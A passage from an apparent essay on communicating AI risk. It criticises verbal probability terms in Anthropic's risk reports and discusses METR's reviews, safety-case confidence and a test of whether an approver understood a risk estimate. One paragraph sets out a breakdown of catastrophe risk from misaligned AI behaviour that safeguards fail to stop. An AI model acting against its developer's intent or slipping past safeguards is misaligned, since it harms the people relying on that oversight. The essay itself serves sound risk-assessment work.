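Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe raise a similar problem, because verbal descriptions of risk can't be added together. If each route is "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, meaning a probability of at most 1%, the total could still be as high as 8%. METR agreed, fully or mostly, that each route contributes little risk, but nobody published a total for all eight.

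The invented range in the table runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500, so its top is 200 times its bottom. Even a range this wide is useful, because it shows the approver how little the authors know and gives a worst case to plan for. If the authors can't agree even on a range, they can print each person's estimate separately, without names if necessary.

### Confidence in a safety case

Anthropic's risk reports resemble what safety engineers call a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Evidence supports narrower claims, which in turn support a main claim. It is hard to work out how confident to be in the main claim when the narrower claims are uncertain to different degrees.

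According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 report divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment, meaning behavior that goes against what the developer intended: kinds Anthropic already knows about, unknown kinds that would show up across many situations, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular ones. For each, Anthropic multiplies the probability that the problem exists by the harm it would do and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

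The formula is sound, but its inputs are words. Anthropic rates severe misalignment that is unknown and widespread as "very unlikely", and its safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. If "somewhat likely" means at least an even chance, the safeguards would fail at most half the time, so the probability of catastrophe by this route is at most 5%. Anthropic presumably believes the figure is far lower, but readers can't derive "very low" from these words without its private numbers.

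In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, although the attempt improved the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models act as a panel of experts who revise their judgments in rounds. But copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so the panel could agree on a wrong estimate.

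Authors could use a method based on METR's grid, which takes less work. They would grade the quality of the reasoning and the adequacy of the information behind each of their own supporting claims, and define each grade by its effect on the conclusion, as METR does. A headline of "very low" would be much harder to misread above a table in which eight of 15 claims have significant gaps. Authors have a reason to grade themselves generously, so the approver would still want an outsider's grades as well. Grades also can't replace a statement of which pieces of evidence are critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if they turned out to be wrong. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic for such a statement.

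### Testing the approver

All these proposals improve the document, but an approver can still misread a good document. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warned that fluent AI-written text no longer proves that anyone understands the system. In August 2026 they proposed that the understanding of the people involved should become an explicit part of safety decisions, and that others should be able to assess it.

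A simple check for misunderstanding of a headline like Anthropic's would take a few minutes. Before the meeting, the writers would record the probability they mean, the event, the period and the weakest claim in the argument. The approver would read the briefing and answer the same questions without seeing the writers' answers. If the writers meant 1 in 10,000 and the approver wrote 1 in 50, or one in a billion, they would find the misunderstanding before it affected the decision. The State Department official asked Kent the same question in 1951, but this check doesn't depend on someone becoming suspicious first.

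The approver could pass by copying a number from the page, as readers may have done in the experiments that printed a range beside the word. Better questions would ask the approver to use the number, such as how many of 100 models with this rating they would expect to cause the harm, or which test result would make them withdraw approval. An approver who can't answer the second question has probably understood only the rating.

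A test like this can be awkward because the person taking it is often the author's boss. The authors may hesitate to tell a chief executive that the answers were wrong, and the executive may resent being asked. A board member or outside reviewer could run the test instead and keep the answers on file with the briefing. The record would then show what the approver believed when signing and whether it matched what the authors meant.
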